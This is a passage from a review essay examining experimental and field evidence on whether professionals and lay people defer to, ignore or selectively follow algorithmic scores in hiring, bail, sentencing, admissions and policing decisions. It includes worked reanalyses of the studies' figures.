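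The unqualified fifth candidate provides a better test of whether participants did their own reading. He appeared in all 2,300 trials, and participants chose him in 345, or 15 per cent. Someone picking three names at random would have chosen him 60 per cent of the time, so participants were clearly using some of the information on the screen. However, the AI's recommendations would have helped them avoid him. A participant who took two recommended candidates and guessed the third would have picked him only a third of the time.

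If every one of the 345 bad choices came from someone who had taken two recommendations and guessed the third, there would have been about 1,035 such trials, or 60 per cent of the 1,725 trials with an AI. That is a rough upper limit, and the true share was probably lower, because some of the bad choices must have come from the trials without recommendations or from people who misread a CV. Still, people could have deferred to the AI in many trials. Avoiding the fifth candidate doesn't prove careful reading either, since a glance at his previous jobs would have been enough to rule him out.

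Wilson and colleagues treated choosing the fifth candidate as a failure of attention and dropped those 345 trials. They dropped others because of an error in the early recommendations, which left 1,526 trials. Excluding choices of the fifth candidate would have removed only some of the careless screening. Two out of three people who guessed the third name would have avoided that candidate by luck, and the analysis would have counted them as following the AI.

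A stricter test of deference would give people a file containing evidence against the AI's recommendation, as Kupfer and colleagues did by planting errors in their recruitment dashboard. If people still chose a recommended candidate who lacked an essential qualification, equal merit between the candidates could not explain their choice.

### Professionals who oversee an AI

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. The participants received advice from either an AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow advice from either AI.

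EU Policy Lab (2025), the Centre's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. An overseer who accepts discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice does not filter out the discrimination. Supporters of the deference view can reasonably count this as evidence that a professional put in charge of an algorithm will not necessarily check it.

But the professionals often did not follow the AI's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues report that they followed it in 55 per cent of cases, and the EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote in an earlier summary that they "largely ignored AI advice". If each decision was a choice between two options, someone choosing at random would have agreed with the AI half the time. The advice did have some influence, since according to the later summary the fair AI reduced gender bias without eliminating it. The 55 per cent figure is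 far below the 90 per cent in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, though the tasks were different and the two figures measure different things.

The result therefore concerns which advice people followed more than how much of it they followed. The professionals did not treat the discriminatory AI differently from the fair one. Deference would produce this pattern, but there are other possible reasons for it. When an AI recommends a man over a similar woman, the choice may look defensible on the evidence in their two files. Discrimination is a pattern across many people, so an overseer could read every file closely and still miss it unless she compared dozens of recommendations and saw that women were repeatedly passed over. A professional who shared the AI's bias might also read the files closely and agree with its recommendations.

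More worryingly, Sele and Chugunova found in an online experiment published in 2024 that participants who could adjust the recommendations they received in a prediction task, as a human monitor could, were less likely to do so when a recommendation was among the least accurate. These were the cases where intervening could have done the most good. If participants had intervened at random, they would have adjusted good and bad recommendations equally often.

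This looks like a failure to examine the case, but it could also be a failure to recognise the error. A recommendation can be far wrong without looking strange to someone who doesn't know the right answer. The unusual cases that mislead an algorithm may mislead a person for the same reasons, particularly if both have the same facts. In that case, more time would not help the monitor much, and she would need information the algorithm lacks.

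### What a low override rate proves

Outside the laboratory, the evidence for deference often comes from public offices where officials seldom change a computer's result. In Poland, job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could receive. Counsellors could change a profile but rarely did. When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that she will suffer it again. Officers can change the calculated risk level, but in the great majority of cases they have not.

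Like a high agreement rate, a low override rate fits careful officials with an accurate tool as well as it fits officials who never look beyond the score. Suppose officials override 10 classifications out of 1,000. If the tool was wrong in exactly those ten cases, they have caught every mistake. If it was wrong in 200 cases, at least 190 mistakes got past them. In general, if *e* is the share of classifications that are wrong and *o* is the share that officials override, then

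share of cases with an uncorrected error ≥ *e* − *o*

The override rate therefore means little without an estimate of the error rate. That rate is hard to estimate for VioGén because the police act on the risk level. If they protect a woman whom the system rated at high risk and no attack follows, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

Even many uncorrected errors would not prove that officials had ignored the file. Officials can correct only the mistakes that the file reveals. They may also see a mistake and leave it because an override requires a written justification or a supervisor's approval. In that case they have examined the evidence and still let the score decide, so more reading would not change the outcome.

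Some disagreements never appear as overrides. The Polish counsellors recorded the answers from which the computer calculated a profile, and Spanish officers fill in the form from which VioGén calculates a risk level. An official who expects a result she thinks is wrong can interpret a doubtful answer differently before the system calculates anything. Her decision will then be recorded as agreement with the computer, even though her own judgment determined the result.

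Still, if officials override 1 per cent of results, their review changes the result for at most 1 per cent of people. Everyone else gets the result the computer produced, whether or not an official read the file. A person who hopes an official will correct a mistake has good reason to be concerned about the low override rate, even if it doesn't show how diligent the officials are.

An agency could find out more by giving a sample of the same files to officials who cannot see the score. If these officials disagreed with the score in 20 per cent of cases, while officials who saw it disagreed in 1 per cent, seeing the score would have changed the decision in at least 19 per cent of cases. The agency would still need to know whose decisions were better. Some of the differences would come from inconsistency among the officials, and following the score might have removed mistakes as well as useful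 judgments about the person.

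## The view that experienced decision-makers keep their own judgment

Supporters of the independence view expect a trained reviewer to treat the score as one piece of evidence and to go against it when the rest of the file supports a different conclusion. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to give an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, could also keep people from deferring, though it has little to do with careful reading. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes discounted its forecasts, even when it still did better than the human alternative.

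In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite effect, algorithm appreciation, in which lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to equivalent advice from a person. Both findings can be true, because someone may start with a high opinion of an algorithm and lose it after seeing the algorithm fail. Many reviewers rarely see these failures, however. A judge may hear that a released defendant committed another crime, but not that a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble.

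Aversion to a decision aid is also a poor substitute for judgment. A recruiter who ignores every grade because she dislikes the software will avoid its mistakes but also miss its sound warnings.

### Recruiters who distrusted the software

People may also follow an algorithm they claim to distrust. *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) reports an online experiment with 694 people in France who screened job applications for their employers. About half had done so for at least three years. Each participant read an advertisement for a human-resources manager and summaries of two CVs. One CV matched the job exactly, while the other was weaker in experience, education, languages and management skills.

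A control group chose between the CVs without advice. The other participants saw a recommendation from either the head of a recruitment agency or a fictional matching program called HR Predict. Half of these recommendations favoured the stronger CV and half the weaker one.

Participants rated the agency head's advice as more trustworthy than the program's, by 0.44 points on a nine-point scale. The difference was about the same when the advice was wrong. But 55.4 per cent ranked the weaker CV first when the program recommended it, compared with 40 per cent when the agency head recommended it and 35.8 per cent without advice.

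The marks they gave the two CVs show the same effect. On a ten-point scale, the control group gave the stronger CV an average lead of 0.54 points. When the program favoured the weaker CV, that CV led by about 0.2 points. When the program favoured the stronger CV, its lead was barely larger than in the control group. More than a third of these recruiters would have chosen badly without advice, yet good advice helped them little and bad advice made their judgments clearly worse.

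This is a problem for the independence view, because the participants were professionals and were sceptical of the program. They had also read the CVs. Before the participants chose, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux asked them to identify differences between the two and checked that they were paying attention. The researchers are reluctant to call the result automation bias, because many people preferred the weaker CV unaided, and participants may have assumed that the program had noticed something they had missed.

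More experienced recruiters seemed, if anything, more likely to follow the program's bad advice. This result is shaky because it is borderline statistically significant and the paper is unclear about whether the analysis covered the 156 people who saw that advice or all 287 who saw any advice from the program. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that the recruiters had the wrong kind of experience, since only 5 per cent regularly used such tools and 63 per cent had never used one. Years of reading CVs may teach recruiters a good deal about applicants without teaching them how software goes wrong. Recruiters who had used such a tool trusted the program less.

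### Two scores for the same applicant

The best evidence for independent judgment comes from people doing their ordinary jobs. In the admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, officers saw a score for each of 19,545 applicants. The score came from one of two models, chosen at random for each applicant, and the officers did not know which. One model was trained on the university's decisions from the 2020–21 round, and the other on decisions from both 2019–20 and 2020–21.

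The models were about equally good at anticipating the university's choices. In a test on past applications, the first gave a successful applicant a higher score than an unsuccessful one in about 87 per cent of pairs, and the second in about 88 per cent. Yet they put 14,305 applicants, or 73.2 per cent, in different deciles. For these applicants, chance decided whether the officer saw the higher or the lower score:

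| Model that gave the higher score | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one year | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | 0.29 |
| Trained on two years | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | 0.56 |
| Both groups together | 14,305 | 4.38% | 3.96% | 0.42 |

The overall difference of 0.42 percentage points has a standard error of 0.33 and a *p*-value of 0.21. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. Lee and colleagues also found no clear effect among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, who had the best prospects of getting in.

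Because the chance of admission was so low, an effect of 0.42 percentage points would raise it by about a tenth, from 3.96 to 4.38 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.23 to 1.07 points. At the upper end, the more favourable score would improve an applicant's chance by a little over a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out the possibility that officers mechanically admit applicants with high scores, but not that the scores have an influence large enough to matter to an applicant.

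The two scores were also usually close, which made the differences easy to dismiss. When the scores differed, the gap averaged about two steps on the ten-step scale, and it was one or two steps for seven in ten of these applicants.

If officers were relying on the score, wider gaps should have had larger effects. Lee and colleagues report that the estimates instead jumped between positive and negative as the gap grew, and they treat the jumps as noise. Some of the jumps, however, seem to come from a slip in their table. For applicants whom the one-year model placed three steps higher, the table gives an effect of −3.7 percentage points. The admission rates beside it are 5.31 per cent with the higher score on display and 1.57 per cent with the lower one, which makes the effect +3.7. The other rows for that group have the same reversal. With the signs corrected and the two groups combined,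 the admission rates give these effects:

| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Effect of showing the higher score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 6,375 | −0.5 |
| 2 steps | 3,880 | +1.3 |
| 3 steps | 2,213 | +2.4 |
| 4 steps | 1,156 | +0.4 |
| 5 steps | 462 | −4.3 |
| 6 steps | 164 | +1.2 |

The pattern is still erratic. It reverses at five steps, which a real effect should not do. But across all gaps from two to six steps, the higher score is associated with an admission rate about 1.1 percentage points higher, on a base of about 3.1 per cent. The standard error is about 0.4, so chance would not often produce a difference this large. Nobody planned this comparison in advance, and researchers can often find a difference by regrouping their data afterwards, so it does not overturn the overall finding of no effect. It does make that finding less certain, and it is a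 good reason to repeat the experiment with wider gaps.

### Why decisions can track a score that nobody uses

Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that officers were using it. But they had trained the models to predict admission, so the rates would have risen even if no officer had looked at the score.

In a trial in an American court, staff calculated a risk score for every defendant but showed it to the judge in only about half of the cases. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found that defendants with higher scores got harsher decisions in both halves. Even without seeing the score, the judge was responding to some of the same facts that went into it, such as past convictions.

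### The bail trial in Wisconsin

The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, and tested the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor tool that many American judges see before trial. Soon after an arrest, a judge in the county decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. A clerk numbered the cases as they came in. For even-numbered cases, staff gave the judge a printout of the person's risk scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation for one of the two options. The judge got no printout for odd-numbered cases.

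The judge also had a file with more information than the tool's nine factors. It always included a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes described the person's job, family and time in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or earlier offences.

Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The judge chose a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without a printout and in 705 of the 948 cases with one. The printout made almost no difference to how often the judge chose a signature bond, but opposite effects in different cases could have cancelled out.

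Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compare the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations in the same 1,891 cases. Their counts give the following rates of cash bail:

| Tool's recommendation | Cash bail without the printout | Cash bail with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
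| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge responded to the tool by moving towards bail where it recommended bail and away from bail where it did not, and the two shifts cancelled out. Agreement with the tool rose from 69.9 to 75.5 per cent, an increase of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write in their review that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. The table by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives about 70 per cent as the agreement rate when the judge had *not* seen the recommendation. Agreement was 5.6 points higher with the printout, and only that increase can be attributed to it, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. Even with the printout, the judge went against the tool in about a quarter of cases, usually to be more lenient.

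To find out whether the printout improved the decisions, the researchers had to deal with a gap in the evidence. A judge can make two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind, because nobody knows what the person would have done. Randomisation offers a way round this. Everyone who would have behaved well on a signature bond either got one or got cash bail, so

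wrongly given bail = all who would have behaved well − those who got a signature bond and behaved well

Chance decided who was in which group, so the share of people who would have behaved well should be about the same in both. It therefore drops out when the groups are compared:

change in error rate = (*m*₁ − *b*₁) − (*m*₀ − *b*₀)

Here *m* is the share of all cases in which the person got a signature bond and misbehaved, and *b* is the share in which the person got one and behaved well. The subscript is 1 for cases with the printout and 0 for cases without it.

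With the printout, 221 people on signature bonds missed court and 484 did not. Without it, 218 missed court and 487 did not. The formula gives an increase in errors of 0.8 percentage points for missed court dates. It gives a decrease of 1.7 points for new crimes of any kind and an increase of 2.0 points for new violent crimes.

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, and Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the tool did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. But in a simple comparison of groups this size, chance could move the results by roughly five to seven points in either direction, so the trial could have missed a useful improvement or some harm.

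Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimate what would have happened if the court had always followed the tool's recommendations. For missed court dates and violent crime, this would have led to significantly more errors than the judge made, with or without the printout. In particular, the court would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well. This supports the independence view more strongly than the small effect of the printout does, because it suggests that the judge's own judgment was worth keeping, at least by this measure.

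The result depends partly on how one counts errors. The comparison gives equal weight to unnecessary bail, a missed court date and a violent crime. Imai and colleagues found the tool's recommendations too severe unless a county regards misconduct before trial as serious enough, as some might. They also found hints that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom the tool rated as risky, but no substantial effect on racial differences. These results all come from early data in one county.

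### Sentencing in Virginia and Pennsylvania

Virginia introduced risk scores into felony sentencing so that courts could keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 study of the reform, as Lee and colleagues summarise it, found that judges used the scores, giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The reform did not bring the gains in public safety that its designers had expected.

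Judges may have been lenient towards the young without disputing the forecast, since a judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that youth calls for a lighter sentence. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges also tended to be more lenient than the tool with married and employed defendants, and harsher with Black defendants. Letting judges rely on their own judgment therefore also leaves room for prejudice.

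Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find the declining use of the scores reassuring, because use would have risen if judges were becoming more deferential. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that judges will rely on a tool more as they get used to it. But the decline is not evidence that judges read more closely, since they may have seen the scores fail or lost interest once the reform was no longer new.

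Pennsylvania's experience suggests that when a tool goes unused, it does not always mean that professional judgment has prevailed. In 2020 the state introduced an instrument that adds up points for age, gender, earlier convictions and other factors, and sorts people into low, typical and high risk of another conviction. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges about it, as well as probation officers and current and former staff of the state's sentencing commission. Almost all of the judges ignored it. Only two consulted it regularly, and neither could remember a case in which it had changed what they did.

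However, the judges had very little to resist, because the commission had removed the risk score from their form after years of public criticism. Only a small box remained, which read "Additional Information" for people at low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else. The commission meant the first message to prompt the judge to order a report on the defendant's background before sentencing, but the message did not show whether the risk was low or high.

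Many judges did not know what the box was for or where to find it. One judge, who did not believe that the county had such a tool, phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Those who knew about it had settled habits about when to order a report, and nearly half of the judges did not find the reports useful. Ordering a report could also keep a defendant in jail for another two months.

Pruss argues that this was mainly due to how the state designed and publicised the tool, not to distrust of algorithms. Most of the judges wanted more data when sentencing, and some were enthusiastic about other risk tools. Several did object that a formula overlooks a person's humanity or that an experienced judge doesn't need one, but usually as a secondary complaint.

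Only 17 per cent of the judges whom Pruss approached agreed to take part, but this probably does not overstate how much judges ignored the tool. Judges interested in risk tools were more likely to accept, and some declined because they knew nothing about this one. The commission's analysis also found that judges' decisions to order reports matched the tool's advice no more often than before. The study is good evidence that a tool can have no effect, but weak evidence that judges can resist the influence of a clear, prominent score.

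### Whether judges rely too much on scores

After reviewing this research in March 2026, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concluded that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" by judges. This is a fair description of the average effect on court decisions. The Wisconsin judge moved only a little towards the tool, the Virginia judges used theirs less over time, and the Pennsylvania judges hardly noticed theirs.

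The conclusion is less certain for individual cases, because a judge could rely too much on a score in the hardest tenth of cases and ignore it in the rest, and the average effect would still be small. The research also covers few tools, nearly all of them American, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature systematically. They mention one meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, covering 22 observational studies, in which the use of risk tools was associated with lower rates of imprisonment. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so they cannot show whether tools have a larger effect in other places than they did in Wisconsin.

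### Why the field results differ from the laboratory

In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants went along with a severely biased AI in about nine out of ten trials, whereas a more favourable score hardly changed the admissions officers' decisions. Lee and colleagues list several features of the university that might explain the small effect. The officers were experienced, and their office expected them to use discretion. They had essays, letters and other material to read, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to where to direct their attention. But the experiment did not test these explanations, because it varied only which score an officer saw, just as the Wisconsin trial varied only whether the judge got the printout.

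The evidence that expertise helps decision-makers keep their own judgment is poor. Researchers cannot randomly assign years of experience, so they compare people who also differ in many other ways. Greater experience did not protect participants' judgment in the experiment by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, and hiring experience made no detectable difference in the study by Wilson and colleagues.

In Sele and Chugunova's online experiment, participants who could adjust recommendations did so least when the recommendations were worst. Permission to override is therefore not enough to ensure that people correct bad recommendations, although a participant in a short experiment may feel less entitled to override than a judge does. Some of the Pennsylvania judges regarded discretion as the essence of their job. One told Pruss within seconds of starting the interview that voters had elected "a judge,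 not a robot".

A heavy caseload might make people rely on a score, but time pressure alone does not always have this effect. Lee and colleagues cite laboratory research in which people under time pressure stayed close to the advice on the screen. The admissions officers were also short of time, but they did not show the same deference.

How much information the file contains may matter more. In many laboratory studies of crime prediction, participants see only the recorded facts that the algorithm also uses, so they have little reason to think they know better. The Wisconsin judge also had a police officer's account and heard from two lawyers. To test this, researchers would have to show reviewers the same score with either a sparse file or a detailed one, and none of the experiments described here did so.

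The framing of the score also differed. Wilson and colleagues' AI recommended specific candidates, whereas the university's officers saw a number and had to decide how to act on it. Skitka varied how advice was presented in her flight simulator by adding "Verify" to each instruction, but this made no significant difference. Neither field trial compared a rough signal with a firm recommendation.

The contrast may come partly from how the studies set up their comparisons. Wilson and colleagues compared AIs that favoured different groups, and they made the qualified candidates as alike as possible. Lee and colleagues compared slightly different scores for applicants whom the university would mostly have rejected anyway. If only one in twenty of those applicants was borderline enough for a score to matter, an average effect of 0.42 points would mean an effect of about 8 points among the borderline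 applicants, and the upper limit of 1.07 would mean about 21. The recruiters in France shifted by about 20 points when the program recommended the weaker CV, so the officers could have been nearly as easy to sway in close cases without the experiment detecting it.

People in laboratory experiments do not always defer either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions about defendants in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The human-resources and banking professionals in the European Commission's experiment followed their AI in 55 per cent of decisions. These results do not fit a simple division between volunteers who defer too readily and professionals who keep their own judgment.

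A reviewer who resists or ignores an algorithm's score may still give the file little attention. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research from 1975 in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later bail experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a simple two-factor rule best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

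## The view that people follow scores that confirm what they expected

A judge might accept a high risk score for one defendant and dismiss the same score for another because only the first defendant seems to her likely to reoffend. Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence. People adopt advice that matches a stereotype or an existing belief, and give less weight to advice that doesn't.

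On this view, reviewers follow a score more readily when it matches what they expected. Reviewers who defer, by contrast, follow surprising scores as readily as expected ones, and those with algorithm aversion discount both. Psychologists have long found that people need less evidence to accept what they already believe than to give it up. A reviewer may therefore accept a score she agrees with without checking it, but search the file for what is wrong with a score she disagrees with. She would then read some files closely and others hardly at all. If her expectation is a prejudice, she would never check the low scores of the people it harms.

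### How an ordinary override rate can hide the pattern

Suppose recruiters see scores for 200 applicants from each of two groups. The software rates half of each group favourably and half unfavourably, but the recruiters expect less of group B. These invented figures show what they might do:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable scores overridden | 5 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Unfavourable scores overridden | 25 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
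| All overrides | 30 of 200 | 30 of 200 |
| Applicants put forward | 120 of 200 | 80 of 200 |

The recruiters override 15 per cent of the scores in each group, but most of the overrides in group A help the applicant, and most of those in group B harm the applicant. As a result, the recruiters put forward 60 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B, although the software recommended half of each group. An employer would have to count favourable and unfavourable overrides separately to see this, because the override rates alone look like a sensible use of discretion.

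The files from group A may have contained better evidence, so the table doesn't prove that the recruiters were prejudiced, or that the score made matters worse. A favourable score raises an applicant's chance of going forward by 70 percentage points in both groups, from 25 to 95 per cent in A and from 5 to 75 per cent in B. The recruiters could be giving the score the same weight for everyone and adding a constant preference for group A, which they might have had without any software.

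Selective adherence can mean two things. In the weaker sense, reviewers' decisions match a score more often when it fits their expectations, as anyone's would. In the stronger sense, the score influences their decisions more when it fits. Only the stronger kind makes the score a new source of unequal treatment, and researchers need to compare decisions made with and without a score to detect it.

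### Tests with teachers and job applicants

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from human experts. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the experts', so the researchers found no automation bias. This result only compares the two sources, and people might have followed both too readily.

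The second experiment repeated the comparison and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The source of the prediction again made no significant difference. This evidence suggests that selective adherence affects how people handle advice generally, and that an employer would not eliminate it by replacing the software with a panel of experts.

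The third experiment tested civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities' reliance on an algorithm had led to discrimination. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to this kind of bias. That is plausible, but the second and third experiments differed in both participants and timing, so comparing them can't show which mattered. The second experiment's result may also have been due to chance.

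Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, looked for the same tendency in hiring. They recruited 260 German speakers, of whom nearly half were students and 78.5 per cent had no experience in human resources. Each participant saw eight male applicants for an AI manager job and eight for a software developer job. For each man, they saw a photo, name, age, short career summary and suitability score from 0 to 100.

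Two of the eight applicants for each job had Turkish names, and each had a German counterpart with equivalent qualifications. Half of the participants saw nearly identical scores for the two men in each pair. The other half saw the Turkish applicants scored about ten points lower and left out of the software's final selection of two. Participants could move any score up or down with a slider.

On average, participants corrected part of the bias. Those with the biased software lowered the German applicants' scores by 4.0 points and raised the Turkish applicants' scores by 1.9. This closed nearly six points of the ten-point gap, leaving the Turkish applicants roughly four points behind equally qualified German men. Participants with the fair software also shifted the scores in favour of the Turkish applicants, by 1.7 points, although there was no gap to close, so the bias accounts for only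 about four points of the correction.

Only 54 of the 130 participants who used the biased software later said that it had favoured German applicants, as did 15 of the 130 who used the fair software. Those who had edited the scores most were no more likely to report a bias. They may have corrected individual scores that looked wrong without noticing the pattern.

None of this shows selective adherence, in which people with negative attitudes towards Turkish people would leave the low scores alone. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach compared three measures of attitude with the amount of editing for each of the two jobs. The only significant result among the six comparisons was that people with warmer feelings towards Turkish people edited the manager scores more. The correlation was 0.156, so feelings explained about 2 per cent of the variation in editing. If attitudes had no effect, six independent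 tests would still produce a correlation this strong about 7 per cent of the time.

The measure of editing is a bigger problem, because it counted changes in either direction to any applicant's score. Someone who lowered the Turkish applicants' scores further would have seemed as sceptical of the software as someone who raised them. The reported *p*-value is also consistent with an analysis of all 260 participants, half of whom saw fair scores.

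People with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were also less likely to report a bias. These feelings explained about 5 per cent of the variation, again in an analysis that included the participants who had no bias to notice. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that a biased score may let people discriminate passively. Someone who would hesitate to mark an applicant down for being Turkish can leave a low score unchanged. Their experiment is consistent with this idea but does little to test it.

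In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants followed biased recommendations about as readily when the AI favoured non-White candidates as when it favoured White ones. This is some evidence against a strong tendency to follow scores selectively when they confirm expectations.

### When agreement is a good reason to trust a score

Expectations can also come from training and experience. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, tested 124 Dutch police officers with an imaginary AI that predicted escape routes after a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, the officers chose between two places to wait for the offenders, and the AI recommended one. Because the officers were choosing between places, the experiment concerns professional expectations rather than stereotypes about a person.

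The researchers had interviewed other officers to find out which location police would usually favour. Robbers who attack cash machines tend to flee by car along a motorway, for example, so the expected choice was the location near the motorway. Chance decided whether the AI recommended the expected location or the other one, and whether it gave a reason. The officers completed 294 of these scenarios between them and rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7:

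| AI's recommendation | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected location | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Other location | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted the recommendations they expected more, by 0.38 points after statistical adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Giving a reason had no significant effect. Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers follow an AI when it confirms what they already thought, rather than trusting it blindly.

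The 0.38-point difference in trust between expected and unexpected recommendations seems too small to change many decisions by itself. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28 per cent higher odds of following the AI, so a 0.38-point difference would raise the odds by about 10 per cent. If 50 per cent of officers followed an unexpected recommendation, the added trust would lead about 52 per cent to follow an expected one.

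Some officers would also have chosen the expected location without the AI. Comparison with a group that received no recommendation could have shown how many, but the researchers left that group out of the analysis because it was not relevant to the hypotheses they had registered in advance.

More fundamentally, an officer who trusts expected advice more may be reasoning well. Suppose that her experience gives the motorway location a 70 per cent chance of being right, and that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time whichever location is correct. By Bayes' rule, if the AI recommends the motorway, the chance that it is right is

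(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.90

If it recommends the other location, the chance is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

The officer should have much more confidence in advice that agrees with her expectation, but she should still follow advice that disagrees, because it is more likely to be right than wrong. Researchers therefore need to know how accurate officers' expectations are before they can treat greater trust in agreeing advice as evidence of bias.

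The calculation goes wrong if the 70 per cent is an unfounded stereotype. It also goes wrong if the officer's expectation and the AI's advice rest on the same facts, because she then counts those facts twice. A judge makes this second mistake if she worries about a defendant because he is 20 and takes a high risk score as confirmation, when the tool has already added points for his age.

### Race and risk scores in court

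The main example from real decisions is the Kentucky bail reform that gave judges a recommended default, which Alex Albright studied in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). According to Pruss's summary of the finding, judges set aside lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities in pretrial release grew, and the reform did not increase the number of releases overall.

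The policy can therefore widen a gap even if the tool treats both groups alike. Suppose the tool recommends release for 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants, and judges override 30 per cent of the recommendations for the first group and 20 per cent for the second. The judges then release 700 Black defendants and 800 white defendants. An audit of the tool's recommendations would find no disparity, because the disparity arises when judges override them.

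The Kentucky evidence fits the selective view better than the experiment with Turkish applicants does, because the racial disparity grew once judges had the recommendations. A fixed preference for white defendants would not on its own explain that growth. But judges who distrust a lenient default can depart from it only by being harsher, which could make any existing difference in how they saw the two groups more visible.

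In an online experiment, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked participants to predict defendants' behaviour with or without an algorithm's risk score. Participants who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who did not, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. They also wrongly classed fewer defendants, both Black and white, as likely offenders.

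Despite these improvements, Green and Chen found that the score led participants to raise their risk predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. They called such effects "disparate interactions". This result is more informative than a table of overrides because a comparison group made predictions without a score. However, the participants were lay people, and they were predicting risk, not deciding whether to release anyone.

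The Kentucky findings show that selective overriding can matter across a whole state, but they don't establish that it usually does, and results elsewhere differ. The Wisconsin bail trial detected no substantial effect on racial differences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite Lawson and colleagues' 2024 review of 21 articles, which found little evidence that risk tools affect racial and ethnic groups differently, but also few high-quality studies. In child welfare, staff in Pennsylvania narrowed a racial disparity in their tool's recommendations.

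### A score that closed a gender gap

If people only accepted scores that matched their prejudices, showing them a fair score would do little to help the people they underrate. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, found the opposite in a recruiting experiment. They advertised a real web developer job and had technology employers assess the applicants' CVs and interview answers. They randomized whether each assessor saw scores from a commercial AI recruitment tool and whether the applicants' names were visible.

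When assessors saw names but no AI scores, they rated women substantially lower than men. The gap disappeared when the names were hidden, and also when assessors saw both the names and the AI scores. The scores seem to have corrected the assessors' bias against women rather than being dismissed.

The result is stronger than simple averaging would predict. Suppose that assessors would give a man 70 and an equally good woman 60, that the AI gives both of them 70, and that the assessors put a weight *w* on the AI score:

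remaining gap = (1 − *w*) × 10

If the assessors give the AI half the weight, the woman gets 65 and the gap shrinks to 5. It disappears only if *w* is 1, meaning they copy the score. Other explanations are possible. The AI may have scored women higher than men, or the assessors may have given its scores more weight for women. They may also have relied on a stereotype about women only because they had little else to go on, and stopped once the score gave them information about the individual.

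Avery and colleagues also report that using AI in recruitment increased the proportion of women among the top 10 per cent of applicants by 160 per cent. That figure overstates how much seeing a score changed the assessors' ratings, because it also includes a change in who applied. Telling applicants that an AI would assess them raised women's completion rate relative to men's.

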